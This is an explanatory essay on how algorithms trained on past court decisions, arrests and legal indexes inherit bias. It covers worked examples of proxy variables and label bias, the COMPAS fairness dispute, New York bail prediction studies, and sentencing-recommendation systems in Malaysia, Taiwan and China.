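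A developer worried about old prejudices might keep only recent opinions, such as those from 1965 onward. Matthews and colleagues tested this approach by retraining their embeddings with progressively later starting dates. Even when they used only opinions from 2000 to 2020, African-American and Hispanic surnames remained closer than European-American ones to negative legal words and to words for denying a request. The gap on negative words shrank slightly, and the gap on denials stayed about the same. A later starting date would also do little to remove rules that come from slave cases, because judges have restated those rules in later opinions. The researchers measured only the embeddings, so their results do not show how much these associations would change the output of a legal search tool or a language model.

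## How a model trained on past decisions learns their bias

Developers who train software on past decisions usually delete race and sex from the records first. This seldom removes the bias, because other facts in the records reveal much of the same information. A hypothetical example of a court, using round numbers, shows how much of the bias remains and why ordinary testing would miss it.

### Two groups with the same conduct

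Suppose judges have sentenced 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B, and the two groups behaved identically, with 300 people in each committing a serious offence and 700 a minor one. The judges imprisoned 80 per cent of the serious offenders in each group. Among the minor offenders, they imprisoned 10 per cent of group A but 30 per cent of group B. This is bias in application and, as in the Baldus study, it is concentrated in cases where officials had a real choice.

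A developer trains a model on these 2,000 records, using prison as the label. If the model were given each person's group, it would predict a 30 per cent chance of prison for B's minor offenders and 10 per cent for A's. The developer therefore deletes group membership from the records but keeps the seriousness of the offence and the district where each person lives. One district, Northside, is home to 90 per cent of group B and 10 per cent of group A.

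In Northside, the judges imprisoned 189 of the 630 minor offenders from B and 7 of the 70 from A. That is 196 out of 700, or 28 per cent. Elsewhere, they imprisoned 21 of the 70 minor offenders from B and 63 of the 630 from A, which is 84 out of 700, or 12 per cent. Training brings the model's predictions as close as possible to the labels, so the model predicts a 28 per cent chance of prison for a minor offender from Northside and a 12 per cent chance for one from elsewhere.

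The average prediction for B's minor offenders is now 26.4 per cent (0.9 × 28 + 0.1 × 12), and for A's it is 13.6 per cent. Deleting group membership from the data has cut the gap from 20 percentage points to 12.8. It has also raised the predicted chance of prison from 10 to 28 per cent for the 70 minor offenders from A who live in Northside, because the model now gives them the same prediction as their neighbours from B.

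The size of the remaining gap depends on how well the district reveals the group:

remaining gap = gap in the labels × (p_B − p_A)

Here p_B is the average probability of belonging to B, estimated from district, among people who do belong to B, and p_A is the same average among people from A. In the example these are 0.82 and 0.18, so the gap is 20 × 0.64 = 12.8 points. The gap would fall to 3.2 points if Northside held 70 per cent of B and 30 per cent of A, and it would be the full 20 points if Northside held all of B and nobody from A.

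### Why deleting race or sex fails

Real records contain many clues like the district. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, proved a formula much like this one and tested it on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as correct, then deliberately raised men's scores and lowered women's. They converted each application into about 1,000 numbers, mostly with text embeddings, left out gender, and trained a model to predict the altered scores.

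Given the embeddings of one random man and one random woman, a second model could tell which was which 99.6 per cent of the time. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender from the documents, it was still right 81 per cent of the time. When the biased scores favoured men by an average of five points, the first model ranked almost no women in the top fifth of applicants, and the true quality of that top fifth fell.

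In the same experiment, the model slightly favoured women even when the researchers trained it on the original scores, apparently because the embeddings missed some relevant facts about the applicants and the model used gender as a proxy for them. Critics therefore cannot treat a gap between groups in a model's predictions as proof that the past decisions were biased.

Deleting every variable that reveals the group works in the example, since without the district the model predicts 20 per cent for every minor offender. But *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020), a study of pretrial decisions in New York City, found that nearly every variable such models use is correlated with race, including criminal records, so deleting them all would leave almost nothing to predict with. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* points out that there is also no agreed test of when a variable counts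 as a proxy. A postcode may reveal a person's race and also give other relevant information about them.

Removing race from the data can even preserve a bias that a model could otherwise correct. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for Black students than for equally able white ones. A model that includes race can detect that Black students get better college grades than their letters suggest, and adjust for it. Without race, it cannot make that adjustment.

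### Where to put the cut-off

Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn predictions into advice. For example, the program might recommend prison for everyone whose predicted chance of being sent there is above a certain level.

| Who decides | A's minor offenders sent to prison | B's minor offenders sent to prison | Total sent to prison, including serious offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judges | 10% | 30% | 760 |
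| Model, cut-off at 20% | 10% | 90% | 1,300 |
| Model, cut-off at 50% | None | None | 600 |

Both of the model's rows use the same predictions. With the lower cut-off, the gap between the groups is 80 points, four times the judges' gap. With the higher one there is no gap, and fewer people go to prison than before. We can't tell from the records which cut-off is better, because that depends on how bad it is to imprison a minor offender compared with letting a serious one go free. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, call such choices "normative policy judgments" and note that the people who build a tool sometimes make them alone. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that a concern for fairness should affect how people use a prediction, for instance where they set the cut-off, but not the prediction itself.

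A cut-off of 50 per cent, which picks the more likely outcome, is safe here only because the bias is moderate. If the judges had imprisoned 55 per cent of B's minor offenders, the prediction for Northside would be 50.5 per cent, and the program would recommend prison for every minor offender there. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) describes the same jump in hiring. If a biased manager has marked enough of one group's good applicants as bad, the rule that best fits the manager's records rejects every applicant from that group.

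### Why a test on past cases misses the problem

In the example, the same judges, with the same bias, also decided the cases the developer kept back for testing. In those cases too, 28 per cent of Northside's minor offenders went to prison, so the model's prediction looks exactly right.

The test also favours the wrong model. A common measure of error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the actual outcome, counting prison as 1 and no prison as 0. For minor offenders, the results would be as follows.

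| Facts the model uses | Predicted chance of prison | Average gap between B and A | Error on the test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 30% for B, 10% for A | 20 points | 0.150 |
| District | 28% in Northside, 12% elsewhere | 12.8 points | 0.154 |
| Neither | 20% for everyone | None | 0.160 |
| Neither, with the bias corrected | 10% for everyone | None | 0.170 |

The most biased model has the lowest error, and the model that treats everyone as the judges treated group A has the highest. A developer who chooses by error alone will therefore choose the most biased model. Isley and colleagues found the same pattern in the admissions data. The models that best matched the spoiled scores were further from the true scores than a model restricted to 396 criteria that admissions staff considered relevant.

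Fairness checks can fail for the same reason. Many popular ones compare a model's errors across groups and treat the recorded labels as correct. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that researchers often admit the labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias.

Court decisions depend on many things that the law does not allow. Chen (2018), in *Judicial Analytics and the Great Transformation of American Law*, found that judges on federal appeals courts dissent more often just before presidential elections, and concluded that in predicting judgments "accuracy is not always a good thing". *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes a study in which models predicted asylum decisions with high accuracy, mainly from the judge's identity and the hearing date. An asylum seeker's lawyer might want such a forecast, but it would be a poor guide for a judge deciding the next case.

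### Police records, missing cases and feedback

The court's records have label bias, meaning that the recorded outcome differs systematically from what the developer wants to predict. This bias is easy to suspect when the label is a judge's decision. A later arrest seems more factual, but it depends on where the police were as well as on what the person did. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) explains that COMPAS, a risk score that leaves out race, still takes in differences in arrest rates through this label.

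*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that adding a fact can make such a score worse. If two people have three arrests each, the one from a heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences than the one from a lightly policed neighbourhood, because it takes fewer offences there to collect three arrests. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again, so a model that includes neighbourhood gives them the higher score. In simulations where neighbourhood had little real effect on offending, including it improved the prediction of arrests but worsened the prediction of offending. Developers cannot check whether that condition holds from police records alone, because the records omit offences that the police never hear about.

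Missing cases can also distort a model, sometimes in a surprising direction. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) studies police searches. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black pedestrians behave identically. In each group, 20 people act suspiciously, and 10 of them are carrying something illegal, as are 4 of the other 80. Officers search every Black pedestrian but only the suspicious white ones, and they do not record who acted suspiciously.

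| What the model predicts | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a search finds something, using only people who were searched | 50% | 14% |
| The same, counting everyone else as carrying nothing | 10% | 14% |
| Whether the police search the person | 20% | 100% |

The first model favours Black pedestrians, and Rambachan and Roth proved that under these conditions it favours them more as the officers become more biased. This "bias reversal" requires officers to record the results honestly, without planting or ignoring evidence. The other two models inherit the bias. A sentencing recommender is like the last model because its label is the official's own decision, so "bias in, bias out" is broadly right for sentencing recommenders, though it is not true in general.

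Feedback begins when a model's output influences the records that developers later use to retrain it. If the invented court's judges followed the program with the 20 per cent cut-off, next year's records would show prison for every minor offender from Northside and for none from elsewhere. A model retrained on them would predict 100 per cent and zero. With the 50 per cent cut-off, next year's records would show no gap. If the judges instead imprisoned people at the predicted rates, each round of retraining would produce 28 and 12 per cent again, and the gap would remain after the judges who caused it had left. Ludwig and Mullainathan explain that police data have a similar problem, because the recorded crimes that a new patrol program learns from depend partly on where earlier commanders sent officers.

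### The definition of a serious offence

Suppose the developer discovers the bias and corrects the records, so that the rate for B's minor offenders is 10 per cent, the same as for A's. The model now predicts 80 per cent for every serious offender and 10 per cent for every minor one. At those rates, 310 people from each group would go to prison, and the bias in application is gone.

But lawmakers decided which offences count as serious. Suppose 200 of the minor offenders in each group possessed the same amount of cocaine, as powder in group A and as crack in group B. If the legislature makes crack possession a serious offence, group B has 500 serious offenders and 500 minor ones. At the corrected rates, 450 people from B go to prison compared with 310 from A, although nobody's conduct has changed. The model applies the new category the same way to both groups, so an auditor who compares the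 groups within each category will find no gap.

*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the auditor's mistake with the *Griggs* case. Duke Power required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black workers. A statistician who compared only workers with the same education would have seen little discrimination, but only by assuming that the diploma requirement was justified, which was the question in dispute.

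A study of 2.2 million pedestrian stops by the New York police between 2008 and 2011 found that officers frisked 44 per cent of the white pedestrians they stopped and 57 to 58 per cent of the Black and Hispanic ones. Controlling for everything the officers had recorded reduced the gap to 3 or 4 percentage points. But those records included "furtive movements", which was linked to race and did little to predict weapons. Among people equally likely to be carrying a weapon, the gap was about 15 percentage points.

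This method works because the agreed purpose of a frisk is to find weapons, and the frisk shows whether the person had one. A sentence has several purposes, and no later event shows whether crack offences deserved more prison time than powder cocaine offences. To measure whether the definition of "serious" is biased, the auditor would first have to decide which differences between offences justify different punishments. Kennedy's individualist and altruist would disagree about that, as Congress and its critics did.

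### Whether a model is easier to correct than a judge

Several economists and lawyers reply that a biased model is still better than a biased judge, because people can inspect it. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that people who discriminate may lie about their reasons or not know them, whereas anyone with access to a model can change one fact and run it again. Nobody could have asked Warren McCleskey's jury to decide his case again with a Black victim, but in the example, an investigator could change a minor offender's address to one outside Northside and see the prediction fall from 28 to 12 per cent.

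A model of judges can also reveal habits that their opinions never mention. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained a model to predict whom judges would jail before trial, using only the defendants' mug shots. Defendants in the top quarter of predictions were jailed 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The difference between people arrested for violent and for nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points. Race, age and skin colour did not account for most of the effect. Judges were more likely to release people who looked well-groomed or had heavier faces, which explained part of it. People who worked in a public defender's office had not been aware of this pattern.

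Models may be easier than people to correct as well as to inspect. *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), a New York Times article by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, compares two of his studies. In one, employers called back fewer applicants when identical résumés carried typically Black names, but the study could not show which firms were at fault, and changing the minds of thousands of managers is hard. In the other, a health program understated the needs of Black patients because it used medical spending as its label. The researchers and the manufacturer each built a prototype with a better label.

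A model can also remove differences between judges that have nothing to do with the defendant. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that New York City's most lenient fifth of judges released defendants nearly 25 percentage points more often than the strictest fifth. A model trained on all of their decisions, without the judges' names, would give a defendant the same score whichever judge heard the case. It averages out individual judges' quirks but keeps any bias that most of them share.

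The case for inspection is strong, but it depends on conditions that often do not hold. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves say that developers must store the training data and let others examine it, and that without such rules discrimination could become harder to detect. Investigators also need to know who belongs to which group, so a developer who deletes the group variable and keeps no copy removes the easiest way to discover the 12.8-point gap. In the example, the judges' bias is obvious only because the two groups behaved identically by assumption. In a real court, investigators would have to show that B's minor offences were no worse than A's, and the researchers in Georgia needed 230 variables to argue that.

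Measurement can also expose bias in the law itself. An analyst could run the corrected model twice, treating crack as a serious offence and then as a minor one, and report that the serious classification sends 140 more people from group B to prison. Lawmakers decide whether to act on the figure. In 1995 the US Sentencing Commission, which had documented the racial effect of the federal cocaine laws, proposed treating crack and powder alike in its sentencing guidelines. Congress rejected the proposal and kept its 100-to-1 ratio until 2010, when it reduced it to 18 to 1.

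## Risk scores and sentencing recommendations in criminal courts

In a criminal court, a judge may see a risk score, a recommended sentence or both. Researchers know far more about risk scores, because they can compare the predictions with what happened next.

### What the scores measure

The best-known risk score is COMPAS, developed by Northpointe (now Equivant). According to the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, Northpointe derives its scores from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. The company said in 2016 that its formula for predicting future crime includes education and whether the defendant has a job, but it kept the calculations secret. Scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

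Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid scientists to build the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which is simpler and has a public formula. *Triage Score* (2026) describes how the PSA uses the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history to produce a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. For the new-crime score, a defendant gets two points for being under 23, three for a pending charge, and one each for a past misdemeanour conviction and a past felony conviction. A 21-year-old with a pending charge and one misdemeanour conviction has six points, which the published table converts to a score of 4. A 40-year-old with the same record has four points and scores 3. Each jurisdiction then decides which scores should lead to release, supervision or detention.

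A pending charge adds three times as many points as a felony conviction, although no court has yet decided whether the defendant is guilty of it. The charge may well be a good predictor of rearrest, but counting it also means that an officer's decision to arrest someone last month raises that person's score this month.

Arrest is a poor measure of crime because police arrest some innocent people and never identify many offenders. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46 per cent of known violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of known property crimes in 2015. Missed court dates are recorded more accurately, since the court sees who turned up. For this reason *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the research, gives more weight to studies that predict missed dates than to those that predict rearrest.

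### ProPublica against Northpointe

In 2016 ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with court records for the next two years. It counted medium and high scores as "higher risk". The first four rows below come from the error tables in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, and the last row is calculated from them.

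| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not rearrested, share with a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those rearrested, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a higher-risk score, share rearrested | 63% | 59% |
| Of those with a low score, share rearrested | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica relied on the second and third rows. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely to have a higher-risk score. Among people who were, white defendants were more likely to have a low one. Northpointe's researchers replied that a judge sees only the score and does not know who will be arrested again. They argued that fairness depends on whether a given score means the same thing for everyone, and the fourth row suggests it roughly did.

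Both sides were right about the numbers, and the difference in error rates has consequences if judges follow the scores. Chouldechova considered a simple policy that gives low-risk offenders the shortest sentence the guidelines allow and high-risk offenders the longest. If the guidelines allow one to three years, a high-risk score adds 24 months. With ProPublica's error rates, Black defendants who would not be rearrested would serve about five months more on average than white defendants who would not be rearrested (24 × 0.214).

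### Why the two tests conflict

Suppose a tool rates 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B as either high or low risk. Police rearrest 250 people from A and 300 from B. The tool is calibrated, meaning that people with the same score have the same chance of rearrest in either group. That chance is 40 per cent for a high score and 20 per cent for a low one.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
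| People with a high score | 250, of whom 100 rearrested | 500, of whom 200 rearrested |
| People with a low score | 750, of whom 150 rearrested | 500, of whom 100 rearrested |
| False positive rate (high score, among those not rearrested) | 150 of 750, or 20% | 300 of 700, or 43% |
| False negative rate (low score, among those rearrested) | 150 of 250, or 60% | 100 of 300, or 33% |

To keep the scores honest about rearrest, the tool has to give more of group B a high score. But most people with a high score are never rearrested, so group B also gets more false alarms. The general rule follows from counting. Let p be the share of a group that police rearrest, PPV the share of high scorers whom they rearrest, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Out of N people, the tool correctly gives a high score to p × (1 − FNR) × N. Each correct high score comes with (1 − PPV)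 / PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong ones by the (1 − p) × N people whom police did not rearrest gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a high score is equally reliable for two groups, and the tool gives low scores to the same share of people in each group who are later rearrested. If the groups have different rearrest rates, their false positive rates must differ. In Broward County, the odds of rearrest were about 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white ones, so even a tool that met both conditions would have had a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Chouldechova calculated that removing the gap in false positive rates while keeping a high score equally reliable for both groups would mean giving a low score to about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who were later rearrested, up from 28 per cent.

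Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores with any number of levels. A score that is calibrated in both groups can also give both groups' future offenders the same average score, and both groups' non-offenders the same average score, only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate (the share of people with the outcome). The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risk by intuition.

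The exception for equal base rates matters because groups with the same crime rate can have different rearrest rates. In the example, suppose that 500 people in each group committed a new crime, and that police caught 60 per cent of B's offenders but only 50 per cent of A's. The difference in the records would then come from policing, and some score that predicted crime instead of rearrest could have passed both tests. If police caught high and low scorers within a group equally often, 80 per cent of A's high scorers would have committed a new crime, compared with 67 per cent of B's. A score perfectly calibrated for rearrest would therefore exaggerate the danger from group B. If B's members did offend more often, though, the conflict would remain even with perfect records.

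The theorem does not establish which test is right. A defendant who will never reoffend has reason to care about false positives, while a judge acting on the score needs it to mean the same thing for everyone. Choosing between the tests determines who bears the mistakes, which is a political question even when it is expressed more exactly in mathematics. Chouldechova likewise calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

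The restatement is still useful because it shows what each choice gives up. It also gives the critics a proof, which they never had for legal doctrine, that no method can satisfy two reasonable ideas of neutrality at once. But many scores can't be defended under either idea, much as the law in a hard case rules out most results and leaves a few. Northpointe and ProPublica both treated rearrest as the truth when counting mistakes, so neither test can detect a problem with the arrests themselves.

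### The scores after ten years

Later researchers have corrected some of ProPublica's figures, but the argument continues. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that, among people with less than two years of follow-up records, the newsroom had kept some who were rearrested and dropped those who were not. Fixing this lowered the overall rearrest rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent but hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates.

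A 2018 experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that untrained people recruited online predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got nearly the same result, but they also found that algorithms beat people on three other data sets. The gap was especially large when participants did not learn after each answer whether they had been right, and sentencing judges rarely get feedback that quickly.

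Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, tested whether COMPAS scores predict rearrest better than they predict two things they should not be measuring, being under 25 and being Black. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the scores reached 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. The test did not establish that COMPAS measures more than youth, and the result for race also narrowly missed the threshold. By design, a sound score could also fail this test, so these results do not prove that the COMPAS scores are unsound.

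*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* reports that models like COMPAS add racial bias beyond what the Broward records already contain. It also disputes the common claim that making a score fairer means letting more dangerous people go free. If arrest records exaggerate Black defendants' offending, a model that agrees with those records less often may be closer to the truth. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats agreement with arrest records as accuracy. But the article accepts that no reliable data show who commits crimes, so nobody can confirm that the fairer model is closer to the truth.

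Violent rearrest, the outcome that worries judges most, is also hard to predict because it is rare. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) reports that police rearrest only about 2 to 5 per cent of defendants for a violent felony before trial. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 defendants would be rearrested for violence, and a tool flags 40 per cent of them and 10 per cent of everyone else. It flags 12 people correctly and 97 wrongly, so about one flag in nine is right, and a court would have to detain nine people to prevent one violent arrest. For half the flags to be right in this example, the tool would have to flag future violent offenders at 32 times the rate of other people. Pollanen estimates that existing tools flag them at two to six times the rate. Rescaling the scores cannot help, because it leaves the ranking of defendants unchanged.

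Pollanen also shows, in a simplified model, that heavy policing makes the flags less reliable. If police give harmless people in one neighbourhood longer records, more of them are flagged as "high risk", so a flagged person there is less likely to be violent, even if violence is as common there as elsewhere. The model assumes that violent people have the same records everywhere. If heavy policing lengthened their records too, the difference in reliability would shrink.

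American courts have kept the tools in spite of these findings. By Pollanen's count, courts use them to assess more than a million defendants a year before trial, and *Triage Score* reports that dozens of jurisdictions use the PSA. However, Daily Journal's *Prison system ends use of disputed sex offender risk tool for women* (2025) reports that California's prisons stopped applying a risk tool to women four months after a lawsuit. ProPublica had noticed a related problem with COMPAS in Broward County, where police rearrested 61.2 per cent of high-scoring men but 47.5 per cent of high-scoring women, so the same score overstated the women's risk. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes new national rules in Brazil that forbid courts to use AI to predict reoffending from personality traits.

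### New York's bail judges

The best case for risk scores comes from comparing them with the judges they would advise. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Under state law, judges were to consider only whether a defendant would come back to court. The researchers trained a program on defendants whom judges had released, using age, current charge and past record, but not race. Judges had released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants the program rated riskiest, and 56 per cent of those released missed court.

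Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if they had been free. To get around this, the researchers used the courts' roughly random assignment of cases to judges. They started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released. The program chose which of them to jail, highest risk first, until it had jailed as many people as a stricter group of judges. Since all of these defendants had gone free, the researchers could check the records to see who had missed court. The program would have prevented more missed dates than the stricter judges did for the same amount of jailing.

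In a wider simulation, the program could have cut crime (defined to include missed court dates) by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. The researchers also found versions that reduced racial disparities in jail while keeping most of the gain.

These estimates of what would have happened depend on several assumptions. The wider simulation used the behaviour of similar people whom judges had released to estimate how jailed people would have behaved. But the two groups may have differed in ways that a judge saw in the courtroom, such as having a supportive family. The simulation also assumes that judges follow the program and care only about the outcomes it counts. A judge who released a risky defendant because three children depended on that person's wages may have made a reasonable decision that the data record as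 a mistake.

Some later evidence suggests that judges' extra knowledge helps less often than they think. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 per cent of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. In a paper covered by Courthouse News (*Can algorithms help judges make decisions*), Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 per cent of New York City's bail judges made systematic errors about risk.

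In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2020), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull studied the same city and found a less encouraging result. Their program, which also didn't use race, recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. Most of the gap came from defendants who would have missed court or been rearrested. Among them, the program favored white defendants, as COMPAS did in Florida. A simpler model in the style of the PSA produced a gap of about the same size.

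The two studies are compatible, because a program can outperform judges on average and still treat equally risky people differently. Arnold and colleagues define discrimination by error rates, so Northpointe's researchers could give them the same answer they gave ProPublica. New York is also a favourable setting for a prediction tool, because judges there had to decide one factual question, whether a defendant would miss court, and the courts recorded the answer. In that setting a program can reduce bias in how judges apply the law, including the difference between lenient and strict judges, but it cannot show whether someone who might miss court ought to be in jail.

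### Sentencing by the usual sentence

Sentencing recommenders learn from earlier sentences. Courts in Asia have taken this approach further than American ones.

In February 2020, courts in Sabah and Sarawak, Malaysia's two states on Borneo, began to use a program that recommends sentences for drug possession and rape. Sarawak Information Systems, a company owned by the Sarawak government, trained it on cases from 2014 to 2019. David Wong Dak Wah, then the region's chief judge, described it as a guide that would make sentences more consistent. Judges kept the final decision.

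Researchers at the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, reported in 2020 that the developer had removed race from the data. They also thought five years of cases was rather little. If there were 1,000 drug cases and the program distinguished five yes-or-no facts, such as whether the defendant had pleaded guilty, there would be 32 possible combinations, with about 31 cases each on average. Rare combinations might have no cases, and the program would then have to estimate from less similar ones.

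Hamid Ismail, a defence lawyer in Sabah, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation in 2022 that Malaysian criminal procedure did not provide for such a program, and that a client had received too harsh a sentence for a minor drug charge after a judge consulted it. One complaint cannot show whether the program made sentences harsher overall. The statute leaves the sentence open, allowing anything from a fine to five years in prison for possessing a small amount of drugs, and the program recommends a sentence based on what judges in Borneo usually did. Deleting race from the data does not change this reliance on past sentences, and facts such as occupation or home district may still reveal a defendant's race.

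Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, the body that runs the courts, introduced its sentencing information system in 2011, starting with sexual offences. A judge selects the features of the current case, and the system returns the spread of sentences in similar past cases. In 2023 the Judicial Yuan launched a version in which language-processing software, instead of people, extracts those features from judgments. The results are for reference only, and the public can look them up.

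The timing shows the weakness of recommending the usual sentences. In 2010 thousands of people marched in Taipei against light sentences for sexual assaults on small children. A year later the new system gave judges the usual sentences for sexual offences, which the protesters had objected to. A judge who wanted to be harsher now had to depart from a visible average. But the public average also gave the protesters better evidence than a few notorious cases could.

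Article 57 of Taiwan's criminal code lists ten factors that judges must consider in sentencing. They include education and living conditions, but not ethnicity. The article does not specify whether a good education should count for or against the offender. If most judges treat a degree and a steady home as signs of good character, a program that copies their decisions will favour middle-class defendants. This bias is hard to attribute to either the law itself or its application, because the law requires judges to weigh these traits but lets them decide how.

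Chinese courts have gone furthest in using software to guide judges. Ferrari and colleagues describe the Same Type Case Reference system, which finds comparable cases and helps to draft judgments. In 2020 the Supreme People's Court ordered judges to search for similar cases in several situations, including when the rules are unclear. It told them to look first at "guiding cases", which the court selects. Some local courts have software that warns a judge, or the judge's superiors, when a draft sentence is far from the usual range.

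The software works mainly from published judgments, which usually begin with the defendant's sex, ethnicity, education and occupation. The courts have published little about whether their programs ignore these details. Rachel Stern, Benjamin Liebman and two colleagues found in "Automating Fairness?" (2021) that the data were incomplete and the algorithms often untested, and warned that the tools could weaken the authority of individual judges. A warning system makes it harder for a judge to punish someone unusually severely out of dislike, but equally hard to be the first to decide that the usual sentence is unjust.

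### What the designers take as given

Hale argued that people see a new rule about property as interference only if they forget that the old arrangement was also a choice. Designers of risk scores treat the current pattern of arrests as fixed. They also treat the way courts deal with defendants as fixed, which makes the risk of missing court look like a trait of the person. In a New York City study published in 2020, Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah found that a clearer summons form reduced missed court dates for minor offences by 13 per cent, and text message reminders reduced them by 21 per cent. A score trained on the earlier records would have rated some people as unreliable because nobody had reminded them of their court dates.

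Sentencing recommenders use the usual sentence as their baseline. This is a reasonable way to treat like cases alike, and it gives a common standard to judges who would otherwise differ for no good reason. But the people who build the standard can also choose to change it. When the US Sentencing Commission wrote the first federal guidelines in 1987, it began with data on about 10,000 past cases, in which courts had often given probation for fraud, embezzlement, insider trading and tax evasion. The commissioners considered these crimes serious, so they set the guidelines to require short prison terms for many of them. A program trained to match past sentences would have kept recommending probation.

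## How legal search and prediction tools can hold the law in place

Lawyers used tools that sorted past cases long before any program recommended a criminal sentence. These tools can influence the law without telling anyone how to decide a case, because lawyers can cite only the precedents they find. Law librarians have studied this influence since the 1980s, and several took their ideas from CLS.

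### One index for every case

Daniel Webster, the best-known American advocate of the early nineteenth century, probably read every decision the country's appeal courts published. Later lawyers could not, because the number of cases grew too fast. *Collapse of the Structure of the Legal Research Universe* (Berring, 1994) describes how John B. West, a salesman with no legal training, solved this problem. His company published every decision it could get in one standard format and sold an index to them all, the American Digest System.

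West's editors write a short summary of each point of law in a decision, assign it a topic and a "key number", and file it with the others that share that number. A lawyer who finds one useful case can look up its key number to find similar cases from all over the country. The topics fall into seven divisions: persons, property, contracts, torts (wrongs such as negligence), crimes, remedies and government. Berring notes that these mirror the first-year courses at Harvard, where in the 1870s the dean, Christopher Columbus Langdell, had rebuilt legal education around reading cases.

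Printed books can have only one order. Berring, a law librarian, compares the digest to a set of baseball cards that the manufacturer has numbered, though a child may prefer to sort them by team or age. West's editors had to fit every point a judge decided into their scheme, which the librarian Daniel Dabney called "a universe of thinkable thoughts". When lawyers developed new fields, such as civil rights law, the editors split the cases among the old headings. Students met similar categories in class and in the library, and Berring thinks that lawyers eventually forgot that anyone had chosen them.

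Legal categories can hide a claim, as in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976). General Motors had hired no Black women at one of its plants before 1964, and it later dismissed its newest workers first, so all the Black women it had hired after 1970 lost their jobs. Five Black women sued, and a federal judge ruled that they could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not a combination of the two. An index with separate headings for race and sex would similarly scatter such cases.

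However, the judge took these categories from the Civil Rights Act, not from West. The main difficulty with Berring's argument is that the index and the law used similar categories, so it is hard to tell which shaped the other. Joseph Custer, another law librarian, disputed the digest's influence in 2010. Mart (2017) acknowledges in *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* that many lawyers never used books that followed West's scheme.

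Steven Barkan's "Deconstructing Legal Research" (1987) applied CLS to the librarian's work. In a passage that Mignanelli quotes in *The Legal Tech Bro Blues* (2024), Barkan wrote that cases "record the language judges must use to legitimize their decisions" and leave out the real reasons. On this view, a digest indexes official justifications, and a better index only helps lawyers find them faster.

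Richard Delgado, a founder of critical race theory, and Jean Stefancic made the best-known version of the criticism. In *Why Do We Tell the Same Stories?* (1989), they argued that research tools confine thought to "predetermined channels" and so make reform hard even to imagine. Wheeler (2021) explains in *An Introduction to “Critical Legal Research”* that they had three systems in mind: West's digest, the subject headings of the Library of Congress and the main index of law journals. They called the problem the "triple helix dilemma", because these systems reproduce existing ideas much as DNA copies itself. A lawyer finds cases under the accepted headings and argues in those terms. The judge answers in the same terms, and the editors file the new decision under the old headings.

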